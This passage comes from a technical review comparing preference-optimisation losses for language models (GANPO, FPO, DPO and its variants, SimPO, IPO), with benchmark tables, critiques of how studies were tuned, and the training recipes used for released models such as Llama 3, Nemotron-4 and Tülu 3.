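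Another test used the discriminator itself to score answers. The researchers also trained a Gemma2-2B reward model on UltraFeedback, then compared both sets of scores with those of a stronger reward model.

| Sampling temperature | Reward model's correlation | Discriminator's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| 2.0 | −0.50 | 0.52 |

Text sampled at these temperatures is often garbled, so a network that only recognises normal language would do well. The discriminator appears to be good at spotting broken text. It is less clear whether it can distinguish a good answer from a fluent but wrong one, which is more directly relevant to overoptimisation.

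### Keeping two networks stable

GANs have a reputation for unstable training, and a simple case shows why. Suppose the reference model's representation is the number 0, the trained model's is θ, and the discriminator's score is C(h) = ψh. Each discriminator update changes ψ in proportion to −θ, and each language-model update changes θ in proportion to ψ. When θ reaches 0, ψ is usually nonzero, so the next update pushes θ past 0, and the two parameters keep circling the solution without converging.

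Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that relativistic GANs do not always converge without further regularisation. Their version compares individual real and imitation examples, which is the same as GANPO's when each group contains a single point, as here. They damp the circling by penalising the slope of the discriminator's score, and prove that training then converges if it starts close enough to the solution. In their image experiments, training still failed early when the penalty covered only real examples, and became stable only when it also covered the imitations.

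GANPO relies on spectral normalisation, a slow discriminator and the fact that the two models are identical before training. The convergence proof does not apply to it, even with a slope penalty. The proof assumes that the generator is trained only to match the real examples, but the preference loss pushes the language model away from them. Still, margins grew steadily in the published runs, so the safeguards seem adequate for one pass through the data. The researchers acknowledge that the adversarial term makes tuning harder.

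No independent group appears to have published a reproduction or direct extension of GANPO as of December 2026. The closest later work is *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which trains language models with an automatic checker of correct answers and a discriminator that compares their outputs with human examples. It describes two common failures of adversarial training, in which the generator cycles between types of output as the discriminator learns to detect each, or the discriminator stops detecting imitations it could once detect. To reduce both, the method keeps old samples in the discriminator's training data and trains the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps. But this discriminator evaluates features of newly generated responses, so the paper's results do not test GANPO's penalty.

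### A penalty on interpretable features

*Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2024) had already penalised internal drift without a discriminator, using feature-level preference optimisation (FPO). A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a representation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often link a feature to a recognisable property, such as text in French.

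FPO pools each feature's activation c over the tokens of a stored response, then compares the k most active features in the two models:

D(y) = (1/k) · Σ_i (c_θ,i − c_ref,i)²

The method subtracts αβ · [D(y_l) − D(y_w)] from β times a length-normalised margin, inside the sigmoid. Training treats D(y_w) as a constant, so the term's gradient limits drift only on the rejected response. This gradient shrinks as the loss falls.

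Yin and colleagues designed FPO to use fewer computing resources than TDPO, whose penalty computes KL(π_ref‖π_θ) over all possible next tokens at each position in a stored response. If A, B and C are single tokens, TDPO's penalty can also measure C's gain under P2 without new samples, but it requires about 262 million probabilities for a 1,024-token text. FPO needs only a few dozen feature values per response from the reference model, and developers can store these values before training. FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO.

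The gains in quality were small. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, FPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against DPO was 51.7% for Gemma-2-2B and 51.0% for Gemma-2-9B. Against the stronger version of TDPO, it was 50.9% and 50.2%, respectively. FPO also requires a sparse autoencoder for the model being trained. Yin and colleagues used existing ones, which were available for every layer of Gemma 2.

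Developers can choose which features to hold in place. Constraining features linked to French reduced the share of answers in French from 80% to 3%, while the shares in German and Italian fell less. Constraining features linked to harmful content cut the success rate of attacks on the model's safeguards from 30% to 5%, but constraining features linked to safety raised it to 80%.

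## Head-to-head tests and use in released models

Almost every method described so far beat DPO in the paper that proposed it. Those papers used different models, data, judges and amounts of tuning, so their results are weak evidence of how the methods rank. A few studies have compared several losses under the same set-up, and some developers have published the settings they used to train their released models.

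### Six losses on three models

Im and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the regularisers. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-7B-SFT for one pass over UltraFeedback with each of six losses: DPO, SimPO, DPO with a supervised term, DPO-Positive, and their own N-DPO and N-SimPO. DPO-Positive penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, while N-DPO and N-SimPO conserve the total length-normalised probability of each response pair.

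The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4's. The "general" columns give the percentage-point change in average accuracy on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | OLMo, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, general | Llama, general | OLMo, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
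| Before training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% | – | – | – |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% | −2.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% | −1.0 | +3.0 | +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3% | 26.7% | 5.2% | −3.3 | +1.1 | −0.7 |
| N-SimPO | 26.1% | 25.5% | 8.7% | −3.4 | +3.7 | −4.8 |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% | +3.9 | +0.5 | −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% | +0.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 |

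On Mistral, training with the supervised term gave the largest gain in general ability, 3.9 points, whereas DPO reduced it by 2.8 points. However, the model trained with the supervised term scored about 3.5 points lower on AlpacaEval than the one trained with DPO.

The two kinds of test measure different things. In the general tests, the model doesn't write an answer. The option to which it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Training that keeps probability on ordinary, sensible text should help, and displacement can hurt if it lowers the probability of the right option more than that of the wrong ones. AlpacaEval judges whole answers that the model writes. There DPO benefits from contrasting good answers with bad ones, whereas the supervised term teaches the model to write like UltraFeedback's preferred answers. Models from 2023 or earlier wrote those answers, and an instruction-tuned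 model may already write better ones.

This trade-off does not always occur. On OLMo, the supervised term did badly on both measures, while N-DPO beat DPO on both measures with all three models.

After training with DPO-Positive, Mistral and OLMo scored within 0.1 points of their starting models on AlpacaEval, and Llama scored 2.9 points below its starting model. The penalty probably kept the models so close to their starting points that they learned little from the preferences, and a weaker penalty might have done better.

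### Problems with the comparison

Im and colleagues tuned every method in their comparison, including their own. For each model, they tried 45 combinations of settings for N-DPO but only nine for DPO, and they did not publish search ranges for DPO-Positive or the supervised term. The best of 45 noisy runs will usually look better than the best of nine, even when the two methods are equally good.

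The researchers chose the settings using AlpacaEval 1, which has the same questions as AlpacaEval 2 but a weaker opponent, so the final test reused questions that had already guided tuning. AlpacaEval 1 also left little room to tell good settings from better ones, because Llama won 90.0% of its comparisons before any preference training. SimPO scored lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 1 (88.9% against 91.7%) but five points higher on AlpacaEval 2.

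The table's 4.1% for the supervised term on Llama may well come from a failed run. That model ranked 37.7% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, compared with 74.7% for the DPO model. Its AlpacaEval 1 score is 76.4% in the main results, but the appendix gives 93.5% for the same method and model, which is higher than DPO's score. In February 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested a range of weights on a similar Llama model and found a small gain from the best one. A badly chosen weight is a more plausible cause of the 4.1% figure than the term itself.

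Other figures are also inconsistent. N-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 scores are 25.0% on Llama and 25.5% on Mistral in the main results, but 29.4% and 22.1% in the ablation, although the AlpacaEval 1 scores match. These differences are as large as most of the differences between methods. The abstract claims a relative gain of more than 20% on Llama, but a rise from 21.7% to 25.0% is a relative gain of 15%.

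On MMLU, the largest of the general tests, the standard errors are about 0.29 points for DPO-Positive and the supervised term and about 0.41 for the other methods. The smaller error would require about twice as many questions, so these two methods may have been scored on a different version of the test. Without MMLU, DPO-Positive's average gain on Llama falls from 1.4 points to 0.4.

N-DPO consistently outperforms DPO across models, though length normalisation probably accounts for most of the advantage on Llama. The comparison with the supervised term and DPO-Positive is too uneven to support strong conclusions.

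### Eight losses with comparable tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight losses, none of them their own, in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They trained each base model on chat data with supervised learning, then on UltraFeedback, trying at least six values of β and up to four learning rates for each loss. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

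The DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. ORPO compares the responses' odds, π/(1 − π), where π is the length-normalised probability of a response. Cal-DPO, NCA, APO-Zero and ASFT contain terms that depend on each response by itself. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores for the Llama models and average accuracy on six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-14B, which was trained on different data.

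| Loss | Llama-3.2-3B, best run | Llama-3.1-8B, best run | Llama-3.1-8B, mean of best three | Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 5.0% | 10.3% | – | 24.0% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% | 31.0% |
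| NCA | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% | 30.8% |
| ASFT | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% | 30.8% |

IPO's squared loss made little difference to peak quality once IPO had its own β. IPO led DPO by 1.4 points on the 8B model, which is roughly within the noise, and trailed slightly on mathematics. Tang and colleagues had found much the same with older models.

The losses with separate terms for each response did worse on the 8B model, by 5.1 points on average. Cal-DPO had kept the preferred responses from losing probability in Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' runs its best score was 3.6 points below DPO's. Gorbatovski and colleagues didn't track those probabilities, so it is unclear whether Cal-DPO prevented displacement in their runs, but if it did, this didn't improve the answers.

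DPO's loss does not change when both log-ratios shift by the same amount. Gorbatovski and colleagues consider this often-criticised property an advantage. They argue that a loss with a separate term for each log-ratio also makes the model correct the overall level of its scores for each prompt, which uses capacity that could have gone into ranking harder pairs.

Tests of the idea used tiny networks, with 1,000 runs per setting. When half the prompts had an artificial offset in their scores, the two kinds of loss performed equally well in the smallest networks, the difference-based losses did better in slightly larger ones, and the gap closed once a network had more than four hidden units. Without the offset, all the losses performed equally well. The real models follow a similar pattern, with a gap of only 0.5 points on the 3B model and win rates between 87% and 93% for all eight losses on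 the easier task of summarising Reddit posts. However, it isn't obvious that an 8-billion-parameter model lacks the capacity to fit 61,000 pairs. The two groups of losses are also less distinct than the explanation requires, because Cal-DPO includes a DPO-style comparison as well as its separate terms.

In the same study, the f-DPO loss for the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), scored only 28.4% on the mathematics tests, well below DPO. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' 2023 result.

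The supervised term did poorly in a separate experiment. In their original forms, ORPO and ASFT include a supervised loss on the preferred response. When a Llama-3.1-8B model had already had supervised training, removing that loss raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score from 13.4% to 24.1% and ASFT's from 11.4% to 16.4%. DPO scored 23.4%. ASFT's preference loss already contains −log π(y_w|x), so the supervised loss partly duplicates it. The supervised loss also seems to have been weighted at least as heavily as the preference loss, far above the weight of 0.03 that worked best in the February 2026 sweep. The two results are consistent if a heavily weighted supervised loss hurts performance and a lightly weighted one has very little effect.

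### Settings that matter more than the loss

In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 for chat with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.1 for mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, while the best β for Cal-DPO never exceeded 0.0005. Any study that uses the same β for every method therefore constrains the methods to different degrees. The ranking of methods can also depend on how one summarises the runs. On the 8B model, ORPO had the highest single score, but the lowest mean over its three best runs among the four difference-based losses.

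*A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) found that DPO's results improved but varied more as β fell, and chose 0.05 as the best compromise. Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that losses with a reference model had no higher best scores than those without one but worked across a wider range of settings, a benefit of regularisation that a table of best runs does not show.

*Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, compares several algorithms for training an early checkpoint on UltraFeedback. The table shows the average benchmark scores for some of the runs.

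| Algorithm | β | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | – | 55.7 |
| SimPO, better of two runs | 10 | 1 | 52.9 |
| PPO, better of two runs | 0.05 | 1 | 55.5 |
| DPO, only run | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The three runs of length-normalised DPO used the same learning rate, but their scores span 10.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the best runs of the four algorithms. Raising β from 2 to 5 gained 6.6 points, and stopping after one pass over the data instead of three gained another 3.9.

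The developers concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint. But they gave it six runs and standard DPO only one. That one run used three passes over the data, the same number that hurt the length-normalised version. Standard DPO might have improved on the checkpoint with a single pass.

The effect of a training setting also depends on the preference data. For the 70-billion-parameter model, lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ raised the average from 71.1 to 74.4 on one mix of preference data and lowered it from 72.7 to 71.2 on another.

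### The supervised term in published recipes

Two large models from mid-2024, both no longer current, used the supervised term. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes Nvidia's recipe, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's. The ranges for Nemotron-4 are the values Nvidia searched.

| Model | Loss | β | Weight of supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B, first stage | DPO | 0.0003 to 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.001 |
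| Nemotron-4 340B, later stages | Reward-aware loss | 0.001 to 1 | 0.00001 |
| Llama 3 405B | DPO | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B and 70B | Length-normalised DPO | 5 | None |

Nvidia's developers saw likelihood displacement at full scale, even with high-quality preferred responses. Long training also raised scores on one benchmark while lowering scores on others. The developers added the supervised term to limit these problems, and used a reward model to select pairs whose preferred response was good enough to imitate.

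The DPO stage changed scores little. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 61.4% to 61.7%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.99 to 7.90. The next stage replaced DPO with a loss much like Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation. (Nvidia calls it RPO, the same abbreviation as Liu and colleagues' unrelated method.) After one round, IFEval accuracy was 78.2% and the MT-Bench score was 8.21. Two more rounds followed, each using the previous checkpoint as its reference model. The data may have contributed as much to the improvement as the loss did, since this stage used 300,000 examples and the DPO stage used 160,000.

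Meta said it added the supervised term to preserve the desired formatting and to stop the preferred responses from losing log-probability. It also left special formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. Preferred and rejected responses both contain these tokens, and Meta found that including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It suspected that the cause was the same conflict over shared tokens that motivated DPO-Positive.

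Meta's weight of 0.2 is numerically much larger than Nvidia's, but the two may not be in the same units. Meta based its term on Pang and colleagues' method, which averages the supervised loss over tokens. If Meta did the same, then for a response of 284 tokens, the average in its preference data, the term's gradient with respect to the whole response's log-probability has a magnitude of about 0.0007. The magnitude of DPO's gradient starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.0007 only when the margin reaches about 50. Meta's term would then be negligible early in training and matter mainly on pairs that the model already separates widely.

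The supervised term is still used in training at least one specialised model. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. Its developers tried weights of 0.5 and 1 for the term and kept 1. The preferred responses in the training data are critiques that end in a judgement. The developers treat them as ground truth, so they are worth imitating, like the correct solutions in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

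Tülu 3 dropped the supervised term and kept only the reference model and length normalisation. Its β of 5 is less strict than the same value in standard DPO because the loss divides each log-ratio by the response's length. For two 300-token responses, it is equivalent to β = 0.017 in standard DPO. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also uses this loss to compare preference datasets, with β = 5 for seven of its eight models and 0.5 for the smallest OLMo.

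### Better pairs in place of extra terms

Developers of released models have put much of their effort into the data rather than the loss. For Llama 3, Meta discarded pairs in which the annotators saw only a slight difference. It trained the model in six rounds, and the DPO stage used mainly the newest judgements, on responses from the best models of the previous rounds. The Tülu 3 developers found that including responses from the model about to be trained improved the results. The theory assumes that responses come from the reference model, and using responses from recent models or from the model about to be trained brings the data closer to that.

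Tülu 3's final data mix beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on average for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, and using every possible pair increased the dataset from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs but did not raise the average score.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a later report from the same institute, moves further away from imitation. Its developers took good responses that no longer taught the model anything through supervised training, paired them with much worse ones, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The approach comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which argues that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. That paper examined the idea with 21 datasets built from Tülu 3 prompts, tuning DPO with β set to 5 or 10.

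A supervised term would fit poorly with such pairs because part of each update would train the model to imitate responses that are no longer useful targets. The pairs' effect on displacement is less clear. The two responses differ a lot, which should reduce the harm that Razin and colleagues trace to similarity. But a much stronger model probably assigns low probability to a weak model's answers, and Ren and Sutherland expect the most squeezing in that case.

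The choice of loss affects how well some methods of selecting preference pairs work. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares selection methods under DPO, IPO and SimPO. DeltaQwen, which is based on delta learning, was competitive under DPO but fell well behind under the other two losses. Random selection and the original UltraFeedback method did comparatively better with IPO and SimPO, but only with large datasets. Two active-learning methods stayed near the top under all three losses and needed fewer pairs.

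The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (September 2026) describes a DPO failure that could easily be blamed on the wrong component. The model is a mixture-of-experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Its developers trained it with DPO on Olmo 3's preference data, using reasoning from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the preferred response and reasoning from the 0.6-billion-parameter version as the rejected one. Training converged, but accuracy fell below that of the supervised checkpoint. This looks like overoptimisation, so strengthening the regulariser would have been a natural response.

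The same recipe had worked on a model without experts, so the developers examined the router rather than the recipe. Two mechanisms were still adjusting the router to spread work evenly across the experts, at strengths meant for the much higher learning rates of earlier training stages. After the developers switched both off, DPO improved the answers and preserved the model's reasoning.
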